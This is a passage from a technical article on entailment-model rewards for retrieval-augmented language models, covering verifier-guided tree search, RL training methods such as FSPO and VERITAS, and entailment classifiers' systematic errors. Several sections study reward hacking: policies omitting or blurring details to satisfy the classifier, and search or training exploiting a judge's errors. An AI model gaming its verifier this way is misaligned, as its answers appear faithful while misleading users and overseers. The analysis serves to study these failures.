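If the new answer along branch B scores −0.2, B's average falls from 0.2 to 0. The selection values become about 0.85 for A and 0.74 for B, so the search returns to A. In their implementation notes, Xu and colleagues name a related rule, UCT, which doesn't use the policy's probabilities, so the code may divide its attempts somewhat differently.

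The reward as printed keeps each sentence's best score across the snippets, so retrieving another snippet can never lower a given answer's score as long as the earlier snippets stay in the evidence set. Even an irrelevant snippet can cancel most of the penalty for a contradiction. The tree search would then favor the branch with the extra snippet, although its answer is no better. Scoring all finished answers against the same pool of documents would remove this incentive to add snippets.

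### The magazine question in the tree

In the published trace for the question of which magazine is older, the first branch contains the false claim that *The Weekly Standard* dates from 1955. This branch gets a reward of −1.0, which steers the search away from it. The second branch contains the correct date, 1995, and gets an entailment probability of 0.98 and a reward of +1.0. It leads to the answer that *The Weekly Standard* is older.

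The trace is best read as an illustration. As shown earlier, the reward of −1.0 does not fit the stated weights, though the +1.0 does after rounding. The accompanying text also gives the false branch an entailment score of 0.12, which can't be right because its contradiction probability is 0.99 and the two add up to more than one.

The example also doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Unlike the plain system, the improved one had the date of *The Weekly Standard* before the search began, so it might have found the answer in one attempt. Both systems gave the same final answer, so a test of final answers can't detect that the plain system guessed the date and was right for a wrong reason.

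### What the search added

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 7,556 questions from six question-answering datasets. Some questions needed one fact, and others needed facts from several documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, wrote the answers, and RoBERTa-large-mnli scored them. The search ran 24 simulations per question, in a tree with three branches per state and a maximum depth of three.

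They also ran the search and the document selector separately. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| System | Exact match | F1 | Relevant passages found | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 25.8 | 36.1 | 49.6% | 0.15 |
| Search only | 31.2 | 39.7 | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Better context only | 34.5 | 42.3 | 71.8% | 0.13 |
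| Both | 37.1 | 45.8 | 72.0% | 0.04 |

Better context alone raised exact match by 8.7 points, compared with 5.4 for search alone. Once the context was good, search added another 2.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with this many questions. That gain also put the system ahead of its competitors. The best of them, RECOMP, which condenses the retrieved documents into short summaries, averaged 34.8, about the same as the selector alone. The full system had the highest exact match on four of the six datasets, and CRAG had the highest on the other two.

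The search barely changed the share of relevant passages found, even though one of its two actions was retrieving more documents. Either that action contributed little, or the researchers measured retrieval before the search began. The answers therefore probably improved because the search generated and compared more of them.

It is unclear how much the entailment reward contributed, because the plain system got one attempt and the search got 24. Extra attempts can help without any verifier. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small mathematics model on questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Single answers were right 47.9% of the time on average. Taking the most common of five answers raised this to 53.0%, and taking the most common of 25 raised it to 56.2%. The tasks were different, but the 5.1-point gain from five answers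 was nearly as large as the 5.4 points in Xu and colleagues' table. A fair test of the reward would compare the tree search with a majority vote over 24 answers and with simple reranking of the same 24.

### The same model as reward and measure

The fall in the contradiction rate from 0.15 to 0.06, apparently the strongest result in the table, was measured with RoBERTa-large-mnli, the same classifier that guided the search. Any search that favors answers a classifier rates highly will score well when that classifier is also used to evaluate them.

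Suppose the classifier flagged 15% of answers completely at random. A system that wrote two answers and preferred an unflagged one would return a flagged answer only when both were flagged. The measured rate would fall to $0.15^2$, or about 2%, while the true rate of contradictions stayed the same. The real classifier is much better than random, so some of the improvement is probably genuine, but we can't tell how much from these figures. The same doubt applies to attribution precision, a measure of whether the evidence supports the answer's claims, which rose from 0.52 to 0.82 with search alone.

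Exact match is the more independent measure because the classifier isn't used to compare an answer with the reference. But it can miss the improvement the reward is meant to produce, as in the magazine question. To measure contradictions properly, a developer needs a verifier trained on different data, or people who read a sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

Another table in the paper, on the size of the search, seems to mix the effect of the search with that of the selector. F1 rises from 36.1 with one simulation to 40.5 with eight, 43.2 with 16 and 45.8 with 24. But the first row has the same F1 and attribution precision as plain retrieval, and the 24-simulation row matches the full system on both. With the selector and no search, F1 should have been 42.3, so the selector seems to be missing from the first row and present in the 24-simulation row. The maximum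 depth also changes from row to row.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that, with enough simulations, the search will find the best answer, which they define as the one with the highest entailment reward. They assume that the entailment model is close to an oracle of truth. If the model instead gives its highest score to a false answer, a search that converges will settle on that answer. The practical system also samples only three continuations per state, so the best possible answer may never enter the search tree.

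### What a search costs

If each answer has four sentences and the evidence has five snippets, checking every sentence against every snippet takes 20 checks for one answer and 480 for 24 simulations. The policy also has to write 24 answers instead of one.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), estimates that a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it processes. By that estimate, writing 24 answers of 100 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter policy takes about 34 trillion operations, not counting the prompt. RoBERTa-large-mnli needs less computation per token because it has only 355 million parameters, but for each check it has to process the snippet as well as the sentence. With snippets of 300 tokens, the 480 checks take about 110 trillion operations, roughly three times as many as the writing.

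Wei and colleagues found that using 20 to 30% of the computation for evaluation worked well across studies. In this example, evaluation would take over 75%. Cutting each snippet to its most relevant 50 tokens would reduce the checks to about 26 trillion operations. The program can also reuse the scores of sentences that several branches share, provided the snippets are the same.

The search also keeps users waiting. A graphics processor can run the 20 checks for one answer together, but the simulations can't all run at once because each depends on the rewards of earlier ones. Reranking doesn't have this constraint, since the policy can write all 24 answers in parallel. Xu and colleagues concede that the delay before the first word makes their system unsuitable for uses that need a nearly immediate reply.

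### When more search lowers accuracy

A wider search gives the right answer more chances to appear, and it gives wrong answers more chances to receive a score they don't deserve. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculated when the second effect outweighs the first. They assume that one of $n$ candidates is right, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and that the scorer adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The best score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

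$$\hat n=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is between two and three candidates if the quality gap equals the typical error, about eight if the gap is twice the error, and about 91 if the gap is three times the error. Improving the scorer a little can therefore allow a much wider search. The estimate is cautious because a real set of candidates often contains several correct ones.

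Dalal and colleagues tested the idea with beam search, which keeps only the few highest-scoring partial answers at each step. They used 5,975 questions and three language models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Llama model and a Mistral model. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. With this scorer, increasing the beam width from one to four left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With a scorer trained to judge reasoning steps, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

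A trained scorer can still fail outside the field it was trained on. Fadeeva and colleagues used a step verifier trained on mathematics to guide beam search. On the MATH test, accuracy rose from 70.6% for a single answer to 77.4%. On science questions it fell from 56.0% to 44.8%, and in a smaller test it began to decline once the search kept three or more partial answers. Across all five test sets, the search averaged 46.0%, compared with 47.9% for a single answer, and by their estimate it used about 160 times as much computation.

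One reason they give is that a correct step may not bring the answer any closer. A step verifier will score a step highly even if it only restates the problem or lists its conditions. An entailment reward has the same weakness, since a sentence that repeats a snippet scores near the maximum. Restricting the search to three levels limits how many such steps it can take in a row, but doesn't change their scores.

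The risk grows with the depth of the search. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows that errors compound when a search keeps only the best-scoring path, because one wrong choice rules out every correct ending. A 5% chance of such a mistake at each step becomes a 40% chance over ten steps. Keeping more paths helps, and Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it passed over. In the paper's analysis, however, neither method removes the tendency to choose candidates whose scores happen to be too high.

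None of these experiments used an entailment model as the scorer, so they don't show where the limit lies for one. Xu and colleagues' results show no decline up to 64 simulations, where F1 was 46.1, compared with 45.8 at 24. But Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes independent errors, which fits an entailment model poorly because it tends to make the same mistake on similar sentences. If it overrates one wording of a false claim, it will probably overrate others, and a larger search will find more of them. Wei and colleagues describe the rewards used for retrieval tasks as fragile when noisy, and suggest reranking or a vote over a few answers when a reward is only weakly related to correctness.

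To address shared errors, Joo and Klabjan keep partial answers that both score highly and differ from one another. This improved guided search on mathematical problems by 17 to 35% on average, without retraining the scorer.

Verification can still be a better use of computation than more attempts. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), an agent based on the model GLM-4.5 answered questions by searching the web. Increasing the number of attempts in a majority vote from eight to 32 raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8% but took about 560 more tool calls. Adding a verifier raised accuracy faster than further searching did. The verifier was also an agent and could use tools to look for new evidence, which an entailment model can't do.

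Accuracy also depends on how a system chooses its final answer. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the top-scoring answer from their beam search with a majority vote among the finished answers, average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 57.0%, with the same verifier and almost the same computation. That was barely better than the 56.2% from voting on 25 answers without a verifier. Their method reached 63.1% by adding a second model that predicts whether a partial answer will end well, and using the two scores as probabilities of accepting a step. The method therefore sometimes keeps a low-scoring step, so the answers stay varied enough for the final vote to correct some of the verifier's mistakes.

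## Training a language model on the reward

Training changes the policy so that a single answer is more likely to agree with the evidence, without a new search for every question. The developer must decide whether to give one reward for the whole output, judge each sentence, or check each step from evidence to thought and from thought to answer.

### One reward for the whole output

In 2023, Roit and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, training news summarizers with a single reward per summary. Their main dataset, XSum, contains about 200,000 BBC articles and uses the opening sentence of each as the summary of the rest. These opening sentences often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add facts. Human raters judged that the article fully supported only 23.6% of a sample of these summaries.

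Training started from a summarizer that had learned from these pairs, called the anchor model. For each token $y_t$ of a summary of article $x$, the reward was

$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{NLI}}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The entailment term $r_t^{\text{NLI}}$ is zero for every token except the last, where it equals $\log P_{\text{ent}}$, computed with the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. The other term is the KL penalty, and $\alpha$ balances the two.

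Because the reward is logarithmic, it rises fastest for summaries that the classifier rejects. Raising the entailment probability from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 adds only 0.64.

Suppose a summary has an entailment probability of 0.95, and the policy is 150 times as likely to write it as the anchor model was. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the total reward is $0.9\times(-0.05)-0.1\times5\approx-0.55$. An unsupported summary with an entailment probability of 0.05, which the policy is just as likely to write as the anchor model was, gets $0.9\times(-3.0)=-2.70$. The supported summary's reward is therefore 2.15 higher. With $\alpha=0.2$ the difference is only 1.36, so doubling the weight of the penalty removes over a third of the incentive to change.

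A reward at the last token doesn't show which words earned it. Roit and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the value network, to predict the total reward from an unfinished summary. The change in its prediction estimates the effect of each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(y_{\le t})-V(y_{<t}).$$

A token's advantage is the sum of these changes from that token onward, with less weight on later ones. If the predicted reward falls from −0.5 to −2 when the policy writes an invented job title, the drop of 1.5 lowers the title's advantage. Tokens can therefore get different advantages even though the classifier scores the summary only once. This depends on the value network predicting the classifier's score, and the researchers trained it for 5,000 steps before they began to change the policy.

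The table shows results for the largest summarizer, which had 11 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary.

| Training | Entailment rate | Supported, according to raters | ROUGE-1 | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference summaries | 63.9% | 27.3% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation of supported ones only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
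| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

For the second row, the researchers used the same classifier to discard training pairs with unsupported summaries, which left 60% of the data. This helped much less than using the classifier as a reward. The fall in ROUGE-1 matters little, since most of the reference summaries contain unsupported facts. With $\alpha=0.1$, raters also judged more summaries to capture the article's main idea (78.0%, up from 61.6%) and to be concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%).

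### Why readers found more errors than the classifier

The raters were much stricter than the classifier. Three of them checked each summary of 100 test articles and were told to reject it for any unsupported detail, however slight. They were unanimous on 60% of the summaries.

Both measures rose by about 30 points, so the gap between them grew only slightly during training. But by the end the classifier accepted nearly every summary, so its reward gave the policy little further training signal, even though the raters still rejected more than 40%.

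A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries. Of these, 28 added a small detail that wasn't in the article, such as a name, number, place or role. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Another five summaries contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions.

The classifier had passed most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that it relied partly on facts learned in its own training. O'Malley had been an ambassador, so the added detail was true, but the article did not support it. Further training against the same classifier could not remove such errors, because the classifier scores them as correct.

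### Rewards for leaving things out

To see how the policy had raised its score, Roit and colleagues collected summaries of 200 articles from the $\alpha=0.2$ version every 4,000 training steps. They examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label had changed from one interval to the next, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases, the policy had dropped a detail, such as a time or place. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader description, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. It had changed the main claim in 16 cases and substituted a different person or thing in eight. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

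One early summary reported arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after the death of a three-year-old boy. The later summary left out the suspected crime and gave the boy's age as four. The classifier rejected the earlier version and accepted the later one, but it gives only one verdict per summary, so we can't tell which change mattered.

The entailment model might reject even a supported detail. If mentioning the detail lowers the entailment probability by 0.1, the reward falls by about the same amount, and nothing in the entailment term offsets the drop. Only the KL penalty discourages the language model from omitting the detail, because the anchor model would probably have included it.

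That protection failed for the smallest summarizer, which had 220 million parameters. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries, while those of the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better able to satisfy both parts of the reward, and a larger anchor model may give a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which increases the penalty for them.

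The collapse also depended on the training settings. For the main results, the researchers trained the small model with a lower sampling temperature, which makes its outputs less varied. After this training, its test summaries averaged 17.7 words, down from 20.5.

Training against unsupported claims can reduce hallucination without making answers less informative. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reinforcement learning for long answers cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks and increased the level of detail by 23%.

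### A verdict for each sentence

XSum summaries are usually a single sentence, so a low score for the whole output already narrows down where the error is. A single score is much less informative for a chain of twenty sentences. Li and Ng designed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) for such chains after finding that models trained for long reasoning made more factual errors (*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, NeurIPS 2025). On HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to pick the correct one of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that only V3 had answered correctly and traced most of R1's failures to mistakes in the intermediate reasoning.

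FSPO uses the sentence verdicts twice. First it adds their average to the reward for the final answer:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j,$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $v_j$ is +1, 0 or −1 for an entailed, neutral or contradicted sentence. GRPO turns these totals into an advantage $A$ for each answer in the group. FSPO then adjusts the advantage for the tokens of each sentence. Li and Ng list the possible combinations of signs, which reduce to

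$$\hat A=\begin{cases}|A| & \text{if the evidence entails the sentence,}\\ A & \text{if the sentence is neutral,}\\ -|A| & \text{if the evidence contradicts the sentence.}\end{cases}$$

The magazine question from earlier illustrates every case. In the evidence, *The American Conservative* dates from 2002 and *The Weekly Standard* from 1995. Suppose the policy writes four answers with the same three reasoning sentences, of which one is entailed, one neutral and one contradicted, so the sentence verdicts average zero in each answer. Only one answer correctly names *The Weekly Standard* as the older magazine, so its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58.

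| Sentence | Verdict | In the correct answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*The American Conservative* dates from 2002." | entailed | +1.73 | +0.58 (flipped) |
| "Now the other magazine." | neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| "*The Weekly Standard* dates from 1955." | contradicted | −1.73 (flipped) | −0.58 |

Unlike ordinary GRPO, FSPO makes a false date less likely even when the answer is correct, and a true date more likely even when the answer is wrong. If an answer's advantage is exactly zero, FSPO doesn't make any of its sentences more or less likely.

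The entailed sentence in a wrong answer becomes more likely even if it is irrelevant to the question. For example, "*The American Conservative* is a magazine" would get the same +0.58. A policy can therefore receive positive updates for copying facts from the evidence into wrong answers.

The size of the update can also be perverse, because it comes from the whole answer. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The correct date would then get +0.58 in a correct answer and +1.73 in the wrong one. A contradicted sentence gets almost no penalty in an answer whose reward is close to the group's average.

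Sentences that the entailment model labels neutral keep the advantage assigned to the whole answer. This suits plans and remarks, but when the answer is correct, training also reinforces any invented detail that the evidence doesn't mention.

Li and Ng argue that FSPO lets a policy escape a wrong answer it gives with full confidence, because entailed and contradicted sentences always produce an update. Under their formula, this is true only if the answers in the group receive different rewards. If all the answers are wrong and the average verdict is the same for each, every advantage is zero and flipping its sign has no effect.

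### Where the three verdicts come from

FSPO needs a verifier that can tell neutral sentences from contradicted ones. Li and Ng describe the verifier as a language model when explaining the method, but their implementation notes name HHEM-2.1, Vectara's hallucination detector. Vectara calls the model's output a factual consistency score in its announcement, *HHEM 2.1*. The model card for the open version, *hallucination_evaluation_model*, lists just two labels, "hallucinated" and "consistent".

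In one example on the card, the premise is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the hypothesis is "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". The premise doesn't establish whether Manny was also a fan of Wahlberg, so the correct label is neutral. The model gives the pair a consistency score of 0.05, which is low enough to be mistaken for a contradiction.

A developer could set two thresholds and count scores between them as neutral. That range would contain the sentences for which the model's prediction was uncertain. Claims like the one about Manny would still score below the lower threshold and count as contradictions, and remarks such as "Wait" might too.

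Li and Ng don't explain how they converted one score into three verdicts. The guide to their code, nusnlp's *FSPO* (2025), shows the three lines that flip the advantages, but these lines take the verdicts as input. This conversion is worth checking first when reproducing the method. If it has no real neutral class, FSPO penalizes unsupported sentences along with contradicted ones, and the middle row of the table above no longer applies.

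### FSPO against ordinary GRPO

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they used ordinary GRPO and rewarded the answer alone, so the sentence verdicts applied to only about a fifth of the training questions.

Training raised accuracy from 35.7% to 75.5% on the MATH-500 test and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. The gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were also large, with accuracy on HaluEval-QA rising from 36.7% to 67.1%.

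These figures don't isolate the effect of the verdicts. Training on 8,000 mathematics problems with any reasonable reward would probably improve mathematics scores. Guessing between two answers gives 50% on HaluEval-QA, so the untrained models' low scores there may be partly due to not following the test's format.

Ordinary GRPO on the same questions is a fairer comparison. Li and Ng show this comparison as training curves, with no table of final scores. FSPO stayed ahead of GRPO on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. Its reasoning also had clearly higher factuality scores at a similar length, so the higher scores didn't come from writing less.

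FSPO also beat a version of GRPO that added the average verdict to the reward but never flipped a sign. Both methods used the same verdicts, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that attaching each verdict to its own sentence helps. However, the curves cover only one policy and two tests, and the size of the benefit is hard to judge without final scores.

Li and Ng varied the number of training questions with evidence. Results on HaluEval-QA improved up to 2,000 questions but were weaker with 4,000 or 8,000. With 8,000, accuracy on MATH-500 also fell.

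### Checks at each transition

Some policies decide when to search. They write a thought, send a query, read the results, think again and eventually answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VERITAS, which rewards the links between these parts. Zhichao Xu led the team, which is separate from the one that developed Self-Correcting RAG.

They started from the training method of Search-R1, a search agent that learns only from whether its final answer matches the reference. In one failure, the agent was asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned a biography of Walter Sachs that named his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband and sent the same query again.

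VERITAS considers three links: whether a thought uses the evidence just retrieved, whether a query follows from the thought before it, and whether the last thought supports the answer. Existing agents already wrote well-motivated queries, so the team gave that link a weight of zero. The rest of the reward is

$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.05\,R_{\text{evidence-thought}}+0.02\,R_{\text{thought-answer}}.$$

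To check the link between the last thought and the answer, the program tests whether the answer's words appear in that thought, because an entailment model had often rejected sound short answers.

Scoring the link from evidence to thought requires a judge model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so Zhichao Xu and colleagues had it label 27,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 24,000 of them. This smaller judge matched Claude's labels on 89.9% of the remaining examples, up from 75.3% before fine-tuning. On 100 examples that one of the researchers labeled by hand, the smaller judge matched 91 labels and Claude matched 85.

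The judge is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information", which is a looser test than entailment. In the Goldman case, the policy discussed the biography before misreading it. The team classes this as a failure, but a judge that took the prompt literally could pass it. The reward is therefore better suited to detecting thoughts that ignore the evidence than thoughts that contradict it.

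VERITAS checks the links separately but adds the results into one reward. It trains the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using a value network to divide credit among the tokens, as Roit and colleagues did. The updates exclude retrieved text because the policy didn't generate it.

### Why the faithfulness weights are small

If each part of the VERITAS reward lies between 0 and 1, a correct answer with no faithful links earns 1.0 and a wrong answer with perfect links earns 0.07, so faithful reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

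The weight also sets how much accuracy the policy should give up for a better faithfulness score. Raising the evidence-to-thought score from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 0.02 to the reward, as much as a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer. With a weight of 0.5, it would add as much as a 20-point increase. The policy would then gain reward by writing thoughts that the judge scores highly, even if it answered many more questions wrong. In the team's tests, performance fell when either weight went above 0.05.

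Even a reward this small can change the policy, because PPO compares each reward with the value network's prediction. If the policy always answers a question correctly, the value network learns to predict the 1.0, and only the faithfulness scores still vary. The same applies to questions it always gets wrong. The faithfulness reward therefore has the most influence on these two kinds of questions.

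FSPO gives sentence verdicts far more weight. A wrong answer with fully entailed reasoning earns 1, the same as a correct answer whose sentences are all neutral. A correct answer with fully contradicted reasoning earns 0. Both teams used Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but with different verifiers, questions and training methods, so we can't tell from their results which weighting is better.

### Starting the faithfulness reward late

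In early experiments, Zhichao Xu and colleagues applied the faithfulness rewards from the start of training, and faithfulness improved greatly but accuracy fell slightly. They then trained with the answer reward alone for the first pass through the data, gradually raised the faithfulness weights over the next half pass, and kept them constant after that.

The table gives averages over seven question-answering datasets. The format reward in the second row pays the policy for arranging its output correctly.

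| Rewards | Exact match | Evidence to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Answer and evidence-to-thought, from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | not given |
| Answer and evidence-to-thought, delayed | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and thought-to-answer, delayed | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| All three, delayed | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

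Using the entailment reward from the start gave the highest faithfulness, 0.766, but barely improved exact match over the answer reward alone. Delaying it lowered faithfulness by 0.069 and raised exact match by 0.014.

The training records suggest a reason. With an early start, the policy's choices became more predictable and it stayed closer to the original model. Writing a thought that mentions the documents is easier to learn than finding the right chain of searches. A policy that settles early on the easier behavior tries fewer search strategies and is less likely to find the ones that lead to correct answers.

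A developer who mainly wants checkable reasoning might still prefer the early start, since its accuracy was no worse than with the answer reward alone. The team calls the result reward hacking, but a trade-off between two real goals could also produce these averages.

Exact match is a poor measure of reasoning. The format reward, for example, slightly improved exact-match accuracy while the evidence-to-thought score fell from 0.608 to 0.363. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy often wrote its next query without discussing the documents it had retrieved.

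### How solid the VERITAS gains are

The rise in exact match from 0.431 to 0.447 is small but probably real. Three more training runs with the evidence-to-thought reward scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. Their average suggests a gain of about 0.013, a little less than the original 0.016.

It is less clear whether better use of evidence caused the gain. The average weights seven datasets equally, and two of them, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, account for more than half of the improvement. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its increase amounts to three more correct answers.

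The results on individual datasets give little support to the claim that faithfulness helps accuracy, which Zhichao Xu and colleagues base on averages. If faithful thoughts produced correct answers, exact match and the evidence-to-thought score should improve on the same datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match rose from 0.38 to 0.42, the largest gain on any dataset, but the evidence-to-thought score rose only from 0.349 to 0.354. On Natural Questions, that score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match rose by less than 0.01.

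The judge that supplied the reward also produced the faithfulness scores in the table, so the gain has the same weakness as the fall in contradictions under Self-Correcting RAG. The team used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate existing agents, but not for these results.

The policy trained with only the thought-to-answer reward provides a partial check on whether the gains come from exploiting the judge. Its training didn't use the judge, so the policy can't have learned to exploit it. Its evidence-to-thought score still rose from 0.608 to 0.652, about half the gain of the policy trained directly against the judge.

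### Choosing where to attach the reward

A single reward for the whole output works best when the output is short. If a one-sentence summary gets a low score from the classifier, the error can be in only a few places, and the value network can learn to locate it. In a long chain of reasoning with one false sentence, the same low reward also applies to the many correct sentences, so the policy needs many varied samples to distinguish the false one. Roit and colleagues note that their method relies on the learning algorithm to work out which parts of the text affected the reward, and that scoring smaller blocks of text could help with longer summaries.

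When sentence verdicts are correct, they direct the update to the right sentences. But suppose a correct answer contains ten entailed sentences and the verifier wrongly labels one as contradicted. The average verdict falls only from 1.0 to 0.8, but if the answer's advantage is positive, FSPO penalizes that sentence by the full size of the advantage. Under VERITAS, a wrong verdict on the evidence-to-thought link changes the total reward by at most 0.05. FSPO therefore needs a more accurate verifier, and small weights are safer when the verifier's accuracy is in doubt.

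The compute required depends on how often the verifier runs and how large it is. Roit and colleagues ran an 11-billion-parameter classifier once per summary. One training run took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and their main search for good settings took 24 such runs. Li and Ng sampled eight answers per question, so if each answer had ten sentences, the verifier would make 80 checks per question. Their training took about a day on four H100 GPUs.

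VERITAS needs only one judgment for each thought that follows a search, but its judge has twice as many parameters as the policy. The VERITAS experiments used 32 A100 GPUs, and the team estimates that a single run takes several days, partly because of the policy's searches.

Step rewards that take less compute may be enough for some tasks. OpenTrain, a site that indexes machine-learning research, describes a 2026 method that computes its reward from a text corpus instead of a neural verifier. The method trained 4.8 to 8.4 times as fast as four methods with neural verifiers and outperformed them in 18 of 20 comparisons.

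Whether known answers are available may determine the choice of reward before cost does. Roit and colleagues' reward doesn't need them, while FSPO and VERITAS, as published, require a correct answer to every training question. FSPO also uses passages that come with the question, while VERITAS retrieves its own.

Rewarding correct answers also keeps the output useful. A policy that writes only safe, well-supported sentences loses that reward, so the KL penalty can be small. Li and Ng gave it a weight of 0.001. Roit and colleagues had no answer to check and used a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, relying on the anchor model to keep summaries informative.

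Training on FSPO's verdicts without the answer reward would likewise require a strong starting model, because only the KL penalty would discourage the policy from just repeating the evidence.

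## Errors entailment models make on ordinary text

The rewards described so far all depend on a verifier's verdicts, some of which are wrong even when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier. Random errors partly cancel out over a long training run, but errors that recur on one kind of sentence teach the policy to write more or fewer sentences of that kind.

### Shared words

An entailed sentence often repeats words from its premise, so a classifier can do well in training by looking for shared words and ignoring their order. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261.

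Some entailment models assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. HANS tests for this shortcut with 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge." A BERT classifier trained on MultiNLI got every swap of this kind wrong. It also judged every time that sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entail "The lawyer danced." A reward based on a model with this flaw gives full credit to a reasoning step that reverses who did what or drops the condition from a rule.

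BERT's scores are now dated, and McCoy and colleagues reduced the problem by adding HANS-style pairs to the training data, but shared words still cause errors in newer verifiers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verifiers, including GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model with seven billion parameters. They used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labeled datasets, mostly of text written by language models.

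In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most two-word phrases with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that shared few such phrases. A sentence copied from a snippet but with one name wrong may therefore receive a higher reward than an accurate paraphrase.

### Clues in the step's own wording

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses developed habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", makes the count vaguer. The neutral one adds a purpose, "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction contains "not".

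A simple text classifier given only the hypotheses correctly labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35%. The best entailment model tested scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set but 72.7% on the pairs that the simple classifier got wrong.

A verifier trained on these corpora can therefore score a reasoning step partly by its wording. In MultiNLI, "because" is one of the words most typical of neutral hypotheses, and short sentences are more often entailed. If the verifier has learned these patterns, it will score "The museum is closed" higher than "The museum is closed because it is Monday", even when the evidence supports both. An easy test is to pair steps with unrelated snippets. The correct verdict is then nearly always neutral, so confident verdicts of entailment or contradiction must come from the step's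 wording or from facts the verifier learned in training.

Hypotheses written by language models contain clues to the label, as those written by crowd workers do. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict the labels of model-written examples from the hypothesis alone. A classifier trained on one model's data did much better on another model's data than on SNLI, which crowd workers wrote. This suggests that language models share patterns that differ from those of crowd workers. This matters because developers now train many verifiers on synthetic examples.

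### Negation, numbers and dates

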